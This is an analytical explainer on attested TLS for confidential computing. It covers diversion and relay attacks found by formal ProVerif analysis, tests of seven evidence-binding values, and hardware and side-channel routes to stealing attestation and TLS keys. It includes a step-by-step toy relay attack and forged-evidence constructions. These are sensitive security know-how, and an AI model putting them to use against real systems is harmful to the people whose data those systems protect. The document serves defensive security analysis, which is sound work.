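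The client's remaining protection is revocation. Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues said in their presentation that security fails if one compromised machine exists anywhere in the world and its certificate isn't yet on the revocation list. The maker can't revoke the key until someone reports the compromise, and Sardar pointed out in a February 2025 message to the Internet Engineering Task Force's TLS working group that a hostile operator has no reason to report it. Version numbers in the evidence let a client refuse outdated firmware, but they help only after somebody has found the flaw and the maker has issued a fix.

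Definitions of the attack differ in how much the attacker needs. *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026) assumes an attacker who controls the network, has some machine's attestation key, and redirects a connection meant for a specific infrastructure provider. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026), a conference poster, describes a broader attack in which a connection can be redirected to any server anywhere that runs the same software in a TEE. This version needs no stolen key, and the harm it does is much less clear.

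### Between data centres and within one

An attacker may divert a session to a machine far from the intended one or to one in the next rack, and different checks stop the attacker in each case.

In the long-distance case, the client asks for a name such as cloud.example.com, and whoever controls the routing decides which data centre answers. Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues call this "random dictatorship". Both data centres have TEEs running the same program, each with its own TLS authentication key, and the client accepts evidence from either one. An ordinary certificate would prevent the diversion, provided the machines in the other data centre don't hold a key certified for the name.

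In the local case, one cloud operator has two machines. Halden's confidential virtual machine runs on one, and the attacker has extracted the attestation key of the other. The client trusts both attestation keys. The attacker diverts the connection to the compromised machine and signs evidence containing the measurement of Halden's program, regardless of what is running there. A certificate for the operator's domain may not stop this, since the operator may use the same certified key on all its machines. The client would need to identify the specific machine that runs Halden's virtual machine.

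For this reason Sardar recommends combining evidence with a certificate, and claims that an attacker would then have to break that specific machine rather than any machine in the world. The claim holds only if the certified key exists on that machine alone. But confidential virtual machines often start without secrets and request them from a key broker, a service that checks the machine's evidence and then hands over keys. If the broker checks only the measurement, an attacker with a stolen attestation key can send it forged evidence and obtain Halden's certified key, and the certificate check would then succeed as well. Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues treat this as an open problem and ask who should own the long-term key.

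### How ProVerif found the attack

Sardar, Moustafa and Aura found the broader version of the attack through a formal analysis, which they presented at the AsiaCCS 2026 computer security conference. They used symbolic analysis, a way of checking a protocol's design without running it. The analyst writes each message as a formula, such as sign(k, m) for a signature on m with the key k, and sets rules for what anyone can do with the formulas. For example, anyone who knows k and m can construct sign(k, m), but no one can recover k from the signature. The cryptography in such a model never fails unless the analyst adds a rule that lets it fail.

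The attacker in the model has the powers that Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described in the early 1980s. They see every message on the network, and can block it, change it, redirect it or send a new one made from anything they know. They can also take part in the protocol themselves. The forged evidence from the stolen-key attack is easy to construct under these rules:

```
public:          measurement m of Halden's program, nonce n
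attacker's own:  key pair privE, pubE
stolen:          attestation key privA of some machine

evidence    = sign(privA, n || H(pubE) || m)
certificate = sign(privE, pubE || evidence)
signature   = sign(privE, transcript hash)
```

These three lines follow the TLS attestation draft's message formats, as given in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols* (Sardar, 2025). The attacker knows or can compute everything to the right of each equals sign, so they can produce all three messages.

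ProVerif is a program that searches for such constructions automatically. The analyst describes the client, the server, the attacker's powers and the properties that should hold in a formal language, the applied pi calculus. ProVerif translates the description into logical rules and tries to derive a violation from them, for any number of simultaneous connections. It may prove a property, produce a sequence of messages that violates it, or fail to reach an answer. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura extended a ProVerif model of TLS 1.3 by Inria, the French computer science institute, and published their version with comments that the original lacked.

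An attack that ProVerif finds is usually easier to trust than a proof, because a reader can check each message against the real protocol, while a proof covers only what the analyst included. The model assumed that the platform generates its measurements correctly and that the client has the right reference values and public keys. It left out software that changes between the check and its use. It also combined the client and the verifier into one party, so Sardar says it captures only a subset of the possible attacks. The model did allow the long-term key, the TLS authentication key in the evidence and the attestation key to leak.

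### What "server authentication" means in the model

The analyst states a property using events, which are markers in the protocol that record when a participant reaches a certain point with certain values. Sardar formalised server authentication in two ways. In the first, the client records the server's apparent identity and the Diffie-Hellman secret g^xy, the server records its own identity and its g^xy, and the two records must match. In the second, whenever a client completes a handshake with some set of TLS parameters, a server must have completed its side with the same parameters.

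The required strength also needs a definition, because "authenticated" can mean several things. Sardar arranges the possibilities in three levels:

- Aliveness means that the named server took part in the protocol at some time.
- Non-injective agreement means that the server also used the same parameters as the client.
- Injective agreement adds that each of the client's runs corresponds to a separate run by the server, so that an attacker can't use one server run to satisfy two clients.

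Each level has a stricter form that requires the server's part to be recent. For server authentication, Sardar requires recent non-injective agreement. He avoided Gavin Lowe's standard classification because its definition of weak agreement also requires the server to agree on who the client is. A browser or a hospital program normally doesn't identify itself in TLS, so even a good TLS connection would fail.

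In Sardar's system model, identity belongs to the physical machine. Each machine has a chip that stores its long-term key and a certificate for the matching public key, while each virtual machine on it has its own ephemeral key and evidence. This is stricter than the web's usual arrangement, where one name may stand for thousands of computers. The results for the two analysed designs don't depend on that choice, because neither design, as Sardar modelled it, checks any identity.

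| Goal | RA-TLS | TLS attestation draft |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the evidence | Holds | Holds |
| The evidence is fresh | Fails | Holds |
| The attestation key, the TLS authentication key and the client's traffic key stay secret | Holds | Holds |
| Server authentication, in both formulations | Fails | Fails |
| Client and server agree on the session's keys when they agree on the evidence | Fails | Fails |
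| Client and server agree on all attestation and TLS parameters | Fails | Fails |

Sardar analysed Interoperable RA-TLS, a version of RA-TLS in the software repositories of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry association. Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues analysed revision 08 of the draft.

Sardar's definition of server authentication makes an exception for connections in which the attestation key or the ephemeral key has leaked, or in which the cryptography is weak, but authentication can fail even outside those exceptions. Suppose the client wants to reach machine A, and machine B, equally genuine, runs the same program. The attacker forwards the client's messages to B, which responds as the protocol requires. Client and server now share one g^xy, but the client has recorded the server's identity as A and the server has recorded it as B. Sardar emphasises that this happens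 "even under ideal conditions", with attestation working perfectly. In his example, a client that wants to reach a bank's website learns that the computing environment is as expected, but gets no guarantee that the environment belongs to the bank.

The wider conclusion in the poster by Sardar and colleagues, that no attested TLS protocol verifies the server's identity, is too broad. The attacks that Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues presented concern the draft's attestation-only mode, where evidence replaces the certificate. In combined mode, which Tschofenig and colleagues recommend for regular applications, the client also checks a certificate for the server's name, and an attacker without the certified key can't complete the handshake. The criticism does apply to RA-TLS as Knauth and colleagues designed it, because its certificate is self-signed.

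Sardar's tests of possible repairs confirm that the missing identity is a separate defect from the missing link to the session. He modelled five changes to intra-handshake attestation. Some have the server sign with both the long-term key and the ephemeral key, which requires changing TLS because CertificateVerify has room for only one signature. All five restored server authentication, but four still did not guarantee that the evidence belonged to the session's keys. Sardar concludes that preventing diversion requires an infrastructure identity, and preventing relay requires a cryptographic link between attestation and TLS.

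According to Sardar's talk abstract, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, the Confidential Computing Consortium's attestation group, the Internet Engineering Task Force and its research counterpart have all acknowledged the diversion attacks. Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, accepts the findings but objects to the headlines. Its *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* says that the researchers broke a particular protocol construction, and that the hardware and remote attestation remain sound. This describes the formal result fairly, but it is less reassuring for the version of the attack that uses a stolen key, where some hardware has failed and the protocol exposes every client to the failure of one chip.

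Sardar also says that attackers have exploited diversion in practice, citing TEE.fail, Wiretap.fail and BadRAM. These are hardware attacks by researchers, and they are good evidence that a determined attacker can violate the premise about keys, but weaker evidence that anybody has diverted a real customer's connection.

### A genuine machine running the same program

The harm is easy to see when the attacker has a stolen attestation key, but it is harder to say whether the hospital loses anything when no chip is broken and no key has leaked. In this case, the attacker rents a TDX machine in another country, installs an unmodified copy of Halden's published program, and diverts the hospital's connection to it. The program generates its TLS authentication key inside the TEE and never exports it, and everything in the evidence is true.

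The diversion may not have harmed the hospital, because the attacker can't read the records in memory or on the network. If the program takes a record, computes an answer, returns it and erases both, the hospital receives the same answer with the same secrecy as it would without the diversion. Halden's own load balancer makes a similar choice among machines every second, and no one considers that an attack. Someone who believes that only the code should matter could reasonably say that the protocol worked.

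But few services are that simple. Halden's program probably stores records in a database, and it may read the database's address and encryption key from a settings file at startup. If the measurement doesn't cover that file, the attacker can supply their own. The program then writes the hospital's records to the attacker's database, encrypted with a key the attacker chose. The records leak even though the TEE works and the program is unchanged. A hospital that reads the program before approving its hash should therefore look for everything the operator can feed into it, as well as for functions that export keys.

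Diversion can do harm through stored data even when the attacker can't read them. A patient's earlier results are in Halden's database, and the attacker's installation has none of them. It might report that no previous scan exists, which is true of its own database. New records that the hospital sends would never reach the real service.

The hospital also no longer knows where the records are or who is responsible for them. If the law requires the records to stay in the country, diverting them abroad breaks it, however strong the encryption. Halden's contract with the hospital covers only Halden's machines, so there may be nobody to hold to account. Similarly, if two banks buy the same program from the same supplier, a customer of one could end up logging in at the other with every check succeeding.

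Physical custody also matters, even to a customer who trusts only the code. The machine was uncompromised when the connection began, but the attacker chose its location and can keep it running there for as long as they want. An attacker who can take hardware apart has a much better chance of compromising the machine there than in a guarded data centre.

Requirements from the standards side tend to treat this diversion as a failure. Mihalcea and colleagues want attestation to complement endpoint authentication rather than replace it, and they want the evidence bound to the identifier that the infrastructure provider gives the machine. The second requirement means the client must trust the provider. If the provider is the attacker, it can assign the right identifier to the wrong machine. Other ways a client could recognise an operator or a chip belong under remedies.

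### Counting the accepted machines

A hypothetical example shows how much a check on the provider or the chip would reduce the risk of a diversion attack. The figures are invented because no one appears to have published how many machines could be used in one. Suppose the hospital's client accepts the attestation keys of a million machines. Halden's cloud operator owns 40,000 of them, including 2,500 in the data centre that Halden uses, and Halden runs on 20 of those. Suppose also that each machine has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being compromised without anyone having revoked its key.

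If each of N accepted machines has an independent 0.00001 probability of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^N.

| Besides genuine hardware and the measurement, the client checks | Accepted machines | Chance that at least one is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% |
| The cloud operator | 40,000 | 33% |
| The data centre | 2,500 | 2.5% |
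| That the chip is on Halden's list | 20 | 0.02% |
| That it is one specific chip | 1 | 0.001% |

The measurement doesn't reduce the million machines with acceptable keys, because an attacker who has a machine's attestation key can sign Halden's measurement whether or not Halden's program runs there. Against an attacker without a stolen key, the measurement does narrow the set to machines that run the program. But anyone can install a published program, so that attacker can add a machine to the set at will.

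A certificate for halden.example would reduce the number to 20, as long as only those 20 machines have the certified key. If a key broker releases the key to any machine with the right measurement, an attacker with any one of the million attestation keys can obtain it, and the number returns to a million.

The independence assumption is the weakest part of the calculation. A flaw in one generation of processors affects every machine that contains it, so thousands may become vulnerable on the same day, including Halden's 20. Attackers can also choose which machine to attack. If the measurement is the only check, an attacker can buy one machine and work on it until they extract its key. A check on the cloud operator forces an outsider to get at a machine inside the operator's buildings, but it doesn't protect against the operator's own staff, who can reach all 40,000 machines. A check on the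 chip limits the staff to attacking Halden's machines, which they can also reach.

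## Relay attacks and the seven tested ways of binding evidence

A client that accepts evidence from only one specific chip almost entirely prevents diversion, but a relay attack can still expose its data. In a relay attack, the client receives valid evidence from a genuine machine while its encrypted session ends on the attacker's computer. The evidence may come from the chip the client wanted to reach, in which case the identity check passes.

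The idea of a relay attack is as old as attested TLS. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), an edition of the RA-TLS paper, describes a compromised endpoint that claims the properties of a third system, which the attacker also controls. In the hospital example, the third system could be a TDX machine that the attacker rents and loads with Halden's published program. It could also be Halden's own server, as long as it accepts connections from strangers. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for tying evidence to the organisation that runs a machine, describes the attack as two sessions. The attacker opens an attested session with the genuine machine, reuses its report data in a second session with the client, and can then read both.

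| | Diversion attack | Relay attack |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted sessions | One | Two, which meet on the attacker's computer |
| Where the client's session ends | At the machine that supplied the evidence | At the attacker's computer |
| Whose evidence the client receives | That of a machine the attacker chose | That of any genuine machine, possibly Halden's |
| Effect of checking the chip's identity | Rules out all other chips | None, if the evidence comes from the right chip |

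A relay attack also does more harm, because the attacker reads the records. When an attacker instead diverts the hospital to a genuine machine running the same program, it is debatable whether the hospital loses anything.

### The relay, message by message

Suppose that Halden's server puts a hash of the client's attestation nonce and its own public key into the report data, as several products do. Suppose also that the attacker has a copy of Halden's TLS authentication key. The main dispute about this attack is whether the second assumption is fair, which the next section discusses.

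This example uses small numbers to make the steps easier to follow, though anyone could find the secrets by trial with numbers this small. Here g is 2, and every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 101. The toy hash is again the remainder after division by 9,973.

1. The client picks x = 11 and sends a ClientHello with the key share 28 and the nonce 7315. The attacker has redirected the connection and receives the message.
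2. The attacker opens a separate connection to Halden's server. They pick their own secret, 13, which gives the key share 11, and copy the nonce 7315 into their ClientHello.
3. Halden's server picks y = 9 and answers with the key share 7. The attacker and the server now share the secret 75.
4. The server joins the nonce to the hash of its public key, 6808, which gives 73156808, and hashes the result to 4853. It obtains evidence with 4853 in the report data and sends it in the Certificate message, followed by CertificateVerify and Finished. The attacker knows the secret 75 and can decrypt all of this.
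5. The attacker returns to the client, picks another secret, 7, and sends a ServerHello with the key share 27. The client and the attacker now share the secret 61.
6. The attacker copies Halden's certificate and evidence into a Certificate message for the client. The server's CertificateVerify covers the key shares 11 and 7 instead of 28 and 27, so they sign the client's transcript themselves with the copied key, and compute Finished from the secret 61.
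7. The client checks the evidence. The platform's signature, the measurement and the nonce are all correct, and the client's own calculation from the nonce and the public key also gives 4853. CertificateVerify and Finished are valid too.
8. The client sends the records, encrypted with keys derived from 61. The attacker decrypts them, forwards them to Halden's server under keys derived from 75, and returns the answers.

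A certificate from a certification authority doesn't prevent this, because it certifies the same key that the attacker has copied. Nothing looks unusual to Halden's server either, because clients like the hospital's normally don't identify themselves in TLS. The attack may add a slight delay, but the client already allows time for the server to obtain evidence.

The server produced true evidence for somebody it knew nothing about. The evidence contains the hospital's nonce and the server's public key, which were the same in both sessions. The secrets, 61 and 75, were different, but the report data depended on neither.

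### Seven candidates for the report data

In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, accepted for the European computer security conference ESORICS 2026, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) tested which values in the report data would expose such a mismatch. They used ProVerif, the tool that had found the diversion attacks, to model four values that a server could report and three combinations.

Sardar and colleagues started from a version of the earlier model in which they had already repaired the diversion attacks, so any attack that ProVerif still found would be a separate problem. They explain in their working draft that switching binding values means changing a single parameter in the client and the server. Differences between the seven results therefore come from the binding value alone.

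| No. | Binding value | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client's TLS nonce (the random number in the ClientHello) | Meta's Private Processing, in its original specification |
| 2 | The client's attestation nonce | No product named |
| 3 | The early exporter | No product named |
| 4 | The server's public key | No product named |
| 5 | Attestation nonce and early exporter | No product named |
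| 6 | Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, the Confidential Computing Consortium's proof of concept, Meta's updated specification |
| 7 | Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | Revision 06 of the TLS attestation draft |

The public key in rows 4, 6 and 7 is the TLS authentication key. RA-TLS reports the same key, but the analysis covers only intra-handshake designs.

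The list of users has changed. In his April slides, Sardar put revision 06 of the TLS attestation draft in row 5, but the working draft corrects this to row 7. Meta appeared in row 1 until September, when Sardar and colleagues listed its updated specification in row 6.

The security company Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests for WhatsApp, before the relay attacks became known. Sardar (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, says that the reviewers missed the attacks and, according to one of them, used no formal methods. This shows that a careful review can miss a flaw in the protocol's design. Formal methods are not necessarily the only way to find it, because a reviewer who thinks to draw two sessions can follow the relay with pencil and paper.

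Sardar also argues that Meta's original choice gave no freshness because it used the TLS nonce instead of an attestation nonce. That isn't obvious, because a TLS client normally generates a new random number for each connection, and evidence containing that number can't have been signed before the client generated it. The criticism is stronger when a separate verifier appraises the evidence, because that verifier didn't choose the number and can't tell whether it is new.

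### Three levels of binding

To compare the values, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet needed a precise definition of evidence that belongs to a session. They used a correlation property:

```
for all ev, x, y:
    ClientX(ev, x)  and  ServerX(ev, y)   implies   x = y
```

The event ClientX(ev, x) occurs when a client accepts the evidence ev in a session with the secret x. ServerX(ev, y) occurs when a server uses the same evidence in a session with the secret y. (Here x and y are session secrets, not the private Diffie-Hellman values.) The property holds if x and y are always equal. In the example, the client records 4853's evidence with the secret 61 and the server records it with 75, so the property fails. Without an attacker, both would have recorded 51.

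A TLS session has several secrets, and the choice of secret determines how strong the binding is:

| Level | Both sides must agree on | What the secret depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Diffie-Hellman secret g^xy | The two key shares |
| 2 | The client's handshake traffic key | g^xy and the complete ClientHello and ServerHello |
| 3 | The client's application traffic key | g^xy and every message from the ClientHello to the server's Finished |

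Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet call the corresponding properties G1, G2 and G3. Sardar argues that only level 3 matters for the client's data. The client encrypts its Finished message, which contains no secret data, with its handshake traffic key. It encrypts the data it wants to protect, such as patient records or a decryption key, with its application traffic key.

Level 3 implies level 2, and level 2 implies level 1. The reason lies in how TLS computes the keys, which the slides by Sardar and colleagues abbreviate with the functions f2, f3 and f4:

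```
handshake traffic key    = f3( f2( g^xy, H(ClientHello ... ServerHello) ) )
application traffic key  = f3( f4( g^xy, H(ClientHello ... server Finished) ) )
```

Suppose level 3 holds, and a client and a server have completed their sessions with the same evidence. Their application traffic keys are then equal. In the model, different inputs to these functions never give the same output, and in real TLS nobody knows how to find two inputs that do. Equal keys therefore mean that both sides had the same g^xy and the same messages up to the server's Finished. Those messages include the ClientHello and the ServerHello, which together with g^xy determine the handshake traffic key. The handshake traffic keys are therefore equal too, so level 2 holds. Equal handshake traffic keys can only come from equal values of g^xy, so level 1 also holds.

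The implications don't work in reverse. Two parties could share g^xy but have different handshake traffic keys because someone changed another field of the ServerHello in transit. They could also agree on both hello messages but not on the certificate, and then only their application traffic keys would differ. Such a change normally breaks the connection because neither side can decrypt the other's messages. An attacker who also knows g^xy can keep a connection working with each party by decrypting and re-encrypting everything.

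Because of these implications, a design that fails at level 1 fails at all three levels, so one example like the secrets 61 and 75 rules out a binding value completely.

The correlation property does not cover some attacks. If the attacker forges evidence with a stolen attestation key, no honest server has recorded that evidence, so the property holds even though the client is talking to the attacker. If the attacker diverts the client to another genuine machine, both sides record the same secret, so the property also holds. Sardar and colleagues call relay and diversion attacks orthogonal, meaning that a defence against one may not stop the other.

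The property can also fail without an attacker. RA-TLS sends the same evidence to every client, but each connection has its own secret g^xy, so a client on one connection and the server on another record the same evidence with different secrets. A failure is therefore a reason to look for an attack, but the attack itself has to be traced separately.

### Why each value fails

The results fall into two groups. The table comes from the working draft by Sardar and colleagues, and an earlier version of the draft, Sardar (2026), in *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful*, has the same entries:

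| Binding values | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS nonce; attestation nonce; public key; attestation nonce and public key (nos. 1, 2, 4, 6) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Every value that includes the early exporter (nos. 3, 5, 7) | Holds | Fails | Fails |

A repair that the researchers propose reaches level 2.

**Nonces.** The client sends its nonce in the ClientHello, which TLS doesn't encrypt, so an attacker can copy it into their own ClientHello, receive evidence that contains it, and pass the evidence to the client. This works for the TLS nonce as well as the attestation nonce, since a TLS client may put any 32 bytes in the random field and the server can't tell who chose them.

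The report data contain nothing about the server's key, so the attacker needs no secret from Halden's machine, only a TLS key that the client will accept. If evidence replaces the certificate, the attacker can generate a new key. If the client also requires a certificate for halden.example, the attacker needs the certified key, which a cloud operator that runs Halden's load balancer may already have.

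**The server's public key.** When the report data contains the server's public key, the attacker must sign CertificateVerify with the matching private key. If that key exists only inside the TEE, the relay fails at step 6. The binding holds only while the private key stays secret. When the key is allowed to leak in the model, ProVerif finds the relay attack.

According to Sardar, someone else could have the key because a service supplied it to the TEE while the program was running, or because a vulnerability in the program exposed it. *TEE Anchor* rates this design more favorably. It classifies constructions as robust if they put session-specific data, such as the server certificate, into the report data, and as weak if they bind only a nonce. However, a certificate stays the same across sessions, so someone with the private key can use it in a session of their own.

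Rows 1 and 6 have the same results, but they require very different amounts of work from an attacker. Meta's move from the TLS nonce to the attestation nonce and the public key would force an attacker to obtain a private key, where previously they could copy a number. Sardar and colleagues still count the updated specification as vulnerable. That is correct in their model, where the key can leak, but the identical results could suggest that the change achieved nothing.

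**The early exporter.** In a handshake without pre-shared keys (keys the two sides already have, for example from an earlier connection), the early exporter depends only on the ClientHello. Anyone can read that message, so the exporter doesn't prove who holds the session's keys. It still helps because the ClientHello contains the client's key share. In step 2 of the relay, the attacker replaced the client's key share, 28, with their own, 11. Under row 7, Halden's server would compute the exporter from the attacker's ClientHello. If the exporter is 2940 for the client's ClientHello and 8461 for the attacker's, the client expects the report data 4322, as in the earlier example of revision 06, but receives 9843 and aborts the connection.

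The attacker could avoid this by forwarding the client's ClientHello unchanged. The server would then return evidence with the right report data, but it would encrypt that evidence with keys derived from the shared secret, 51, which it computes from the client's 28 and its own 7. In a group of realistic size, the attacker can't compute that secret, so it can't read the evidence or copy it into another session. This is why the early exporter reaches level 1.

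The protection fails if a service in the TEE requests evidence for any report data that a caller supplies, because the attacker can compute the exporter from the ClientHello and request evidence for it. The measured program must therefore refuse such requests.

The failures at levels 2 and 3 are harder to explain. With strong cryptography, the argument about the unreadable evidence seems to rule out a relay at those levels too. But the model also includes weak cryptography, such as Diffie-Hellman groups in which the attacker can work out the shared secret. In such a group, the client and server could share the same g^xy, which satisfies level 1, even though the attacker also knows it. With a stolen TLS authentication key, the attacker could then change the ServerHello, sign the client's transcript and re-encrypt the traffic in both directions. The client and server would have different transcripts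 and traffic keys, which would produce the pattern in the table, although ProVerif may have found a different attack.

Sardar and colleagues say that none of the published security advisories depends on weak cryptography. The advisories for Cocos AI and Contrast concern products in row 6, where the relay needs only a copied key. They don't show how an attacker would exploit rows 3, 5 and 7 in practice. The claim that all seven values are open to relay attacks is therefore better supported for the four without the early exporter.

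**Combinations.** The client recomputes the report data and compares the result, so every ingredient has to match, and a combination is at least as strong as its strongest ingredient. Row 6 does no better than row 4 because the attacker can copy the nonce and has the private key for the public key. Adding a nonce to the early exporter shows that the evidence is fresh, using a number the client chose, but the binding stays at level 1.

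No combination of these values contains a secret that only the two ends of a session share. Sardar and colleagues argue that without such a secret, evidence can't be bound to the secure channel. In an April message, Sardar wrote that evidence needs to be bound to the connection through exporters. Since the early exporter is public, this must mean exporters derived from later secrets in the handshake.

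A further obstacle to level 3 is that the application traffic keys don't exist yet when the server sends its evidence in the Certificate message. The researchers say only that level 3 "may not be possible" during the handshake without additional assumptions.

### How far the results reach

Sardar and colleagues modelled connections in which only the server produces evidence and authenticates itself. TLS also lets the server ask the client for a certificate, but they did not model this and make no claims about other configurations. Their motivating example is communication between AI agents, where both sides may want evidence from each other, so the results cover only one direction of such an exchange.

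As in their earlier work, they modelled only handshakes without a pre-shared key. With such a key, the early exporter would depend on a secret an eavesdropper doesn't have, so the results for rows 3, 5 and 7 can't be assumed to apply. The server would also send no Certificate message, so the evidence would have to go elsewhere.

The symbolic analysis builds on a ProVerif model of TLS 1.3 draft 20 that Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi published in 2017. It treats the TEE as a party that signs whatever report data its software supplies. It covers evidence from Intel TDX, where one layer of the platform attests to the next, and from Arm's architecture, which combines evidence from separate components. ProVerif doesn't inspect a product's code, so the conclusion that Contrast or Cocos AI is vulnerable also depends on the product putting the listed value into its report data.

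As with the diversion results, the attacks are easier to trust than the entry "Holds", which the researchers have revised. On 1 March 2026, Sardar announced that none of the binding values reached even level 1, but the later tables show every value containing the early exporter reaching that level. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs*, the vendor's response to the findings, repeats the earlier conclusion for its own implementation, Meta's, Contrast and the consortium's proof of concept. This agrees with the later tables because none of those four used the early exporter.

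The findings about the products have fairly good outside confirmation. Cocos AI acknowledged the relay attacks, Edgeless Systems published an advisory saying its remote attestation was susceptible to them, and the consortium declared its proof of concept vulnerable and archived it in July. Sardar and colleagues report that participants in the Internet Engineering Task Force reproduced the results, some with their own formal models and a working demonstration. The researchers have published their models but are withholding their exploit code to make real attacks less likely, and they say they took no real data from any system.

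Evidence could be bound to values other than these seven, and the researchers have asked other developers to suggest some. Gu and colleagues, for example, put a hash of the server's key share into the report data. In the relay, Halden's server would report 7, and the client would compare it with the 27 it had received from the attacker. The two would not match even if the attacker had copied the authentication key.

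## What an attacker must already have

For both attacks, the attacker needs a position on the network between the hospital and Halden, which a cloud operator already has. The attacker also needs a copy of Halden's TLS authentication key to carry out a relay against a design that reports the server's public key. Diverting the connection to an unprotected computer instead requires an attestation key or some other way to obtain false evidence. How much the hospital should worry depends mostly on how hard these things are to get.

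### How a TLS authentication key gets out

The easiest key to steal is one that Halden also keeps outside the TEE, for instance on a backup server or load balancer. Anyone who copies it from there can relay sessions without breaking a TEE. Sardar and colleagues list malicious provisioning as one way an attacker may learn the key, and a supplier who keeps a copy would be one example.

A bug in the software inside the TEE can also expose the key. *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link* (Kolga and Albers, 2026) describes such a theft from a proxy, a program that handles TLS for the service behind it. Like an RA-TLS server, the proxy puts the hash of its own key in its evidence and gives the same evidence to every client. An attacker uses a flaw in one of the proxy's libraries to read its memory and copy the private key. They then download the evidence, which is public, and start their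 own server with the stolen key and the evidence. A new client finds a genuine signature and a matching hash, and connects to the attacker's server. SEV-SNP keeps the cloud operator out of the proxy's memory, but it doesn't stop a flaw in the proxy from exposing memory that the proxy itself is allowed to read.

Someone outside the TEE can try a side channel, inferring secrets from the effects of a computation, such as its timing or its use of the processor's cache. Confidential computing is meant to protect the hospital's data from the operator, but AMD's published threat model for SEV-SNP doesn't cover every such attack. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* responds to researchers who showed how a malicious hypervisor could spy on guests through cache and memory-bandwidth controls, and it places all their techniques outside that threat model. AMD's *SNPeek*, about an open-source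 toolkit that measures such leaks on production hardware, describes the techniques as already known. So the secrecy of the key depends partly on whether the timing and memory use of the TLS library's signing code vary with the key.

The attacker may also be able to guess the TLS authentication key. The attestation key comes from the platform, but software in the confidential virtual machine generates the TLS key with random numbers from the operating system or a cryptographic library. Sardar and colleagues point out that these numbers can be poor, or can repeat if somebody clones the virtual machine or restores an old state of its random number generator. If a faulty generator has only 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) possible starting states, an attacker who tests a million keys a second will find the right one within 72 minutes.

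In one such hardware fault, some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values from the RDSEED instruction while signalling success (CVE-2025-62626). Developers can configure OpenSSL, a widely used library, to take its starting values from RDSEED. Sardar and colleagues note that this doesn't show a compromise of any particular attested TLS product.

Weak randomness is a poor argument for better binding, though, because the same software generates the server's Diffie-Hellman secret y. An attacker who can predict y can compute (g^x)^y from the client's key share and decrypt a recording of the connection without a relay. The authentication key alone is at risk only if the generator was weak when the program made that key but recovered before the hospital connected.

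### What the hardware attacks obtained

A thief who wants to forge evidence needs something different from the TLS key. Researchers have shown several ways to get it, and four of them recur in the debate about attested TLS:

| Attack | What the researchers obtained | Physical access | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Secrets from protected memory, including Intel's attestation key | Yes, to put a device on the memory connection | No CVE |
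| WireTap | The attestation key of an Intel SGX machine | Yes, to put a device on the memory connection | No CVE; announcements by Intel and AMD |
| BadRAM | Evidence with a false measurement from a genuine AMD machine | Yes, briefly, to alter a memory module | Firmware update; severity 5.3 out of 10 |
| Fabricked | Access to the memory of AMD SEV-SNP guests | No, but administrative control of the host | CVE-2025-54510; severity 5.9 |

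A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, and the severity scores are those that Sardar and colleagues list.

*TEE Anchor* explains that attacks on the memory connection work because current server processors encrypt memory in a way that depends on the key, the data and the address, but not on time. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the same encrypted bytes appear twice. An attacker who puts a device called an interposer between a memory module and its slot can see when values repeat and work out secrets from the pattern. Intel's platforms keep the attestation key in main memory, so the attacker can extract it and sign any measurement. AMD's platforms keep the signing key in the secure processor, so the attacker would mainly get the guest's secrets, such as a TLS authentication key. Fully fixing this requires redesigning the memory encryption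 hardware.

Vendors mostly reply that they never promised protection against physical attacks. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, whose description fits a related attack called Battering RAM, announces no fix because an attacker with access to the motherboard is outside the threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also says the attack requires physical access and is out of scope, but AMD released firmware updates for several server processors in December 2025 as an extra layer of defence.

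This boundary is reasonable for a machine in a guarded building whose operator the hospital trusts. It fits attested TLS badly because a cloud operator that the hospital doesn't trust has physical access to the machines. If the client accepts every genuine machine, an outsider can also attack Halden's customers without entering the building, by physically attacking a genuine machine they own.

TEE.fail, WireTap and BadRAM give an attacker acceptable evidence, which is only one requirement for a diversion attack, so Sardar goes too far in describing them as diversion in practice. Fabricked doesn't involve diversion either, since it works on the machine that already holds the data. But redirecting traffic is the easier part, so the lack of a demonstrated diversion doesn't make the attack implausible.

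### Reading the key or reading the data

The most serious objection to the relay attack is that an attacker who can read a private key inside a TEE can presumably read the patient records there as well. The relay then gives them nothing new, and the failure is in the TEE, which no network protocol can repair. Cocos AI similarly argues that an attacker must both break the TEE's memory isolation and intercept the connection, which is hard on properly configured current hardware. However, it concedes that its protocol's security rests on that one assumption, and that a good design shouldn't rely on only one.

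Kolga and Albers reply that the key may stay useful long after a brief leak ends. If a bug exposes the memory of Halden's server for an hour, the attacker sees the records that pass through during that hour. With the key, they can impersonate Halden afterwards, on their own server, to clients that had nothing to do with the break-in. Kolga and Albers cite a principle from Joshua Guttman, Paul Rowe and colleagues that attestation should not depend on secrets that a temporary compromise could reveal.

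Size also matters, because a slow leak can expose a key much sooner than a large file. If a side channel leaked one bit a second, extracting a 256-bit key would take a little over four minutes, while extracting a 500-megabyte scan would take about 127 years. An attacker could steal the key this way and then use the relay to get the scan at full speed.

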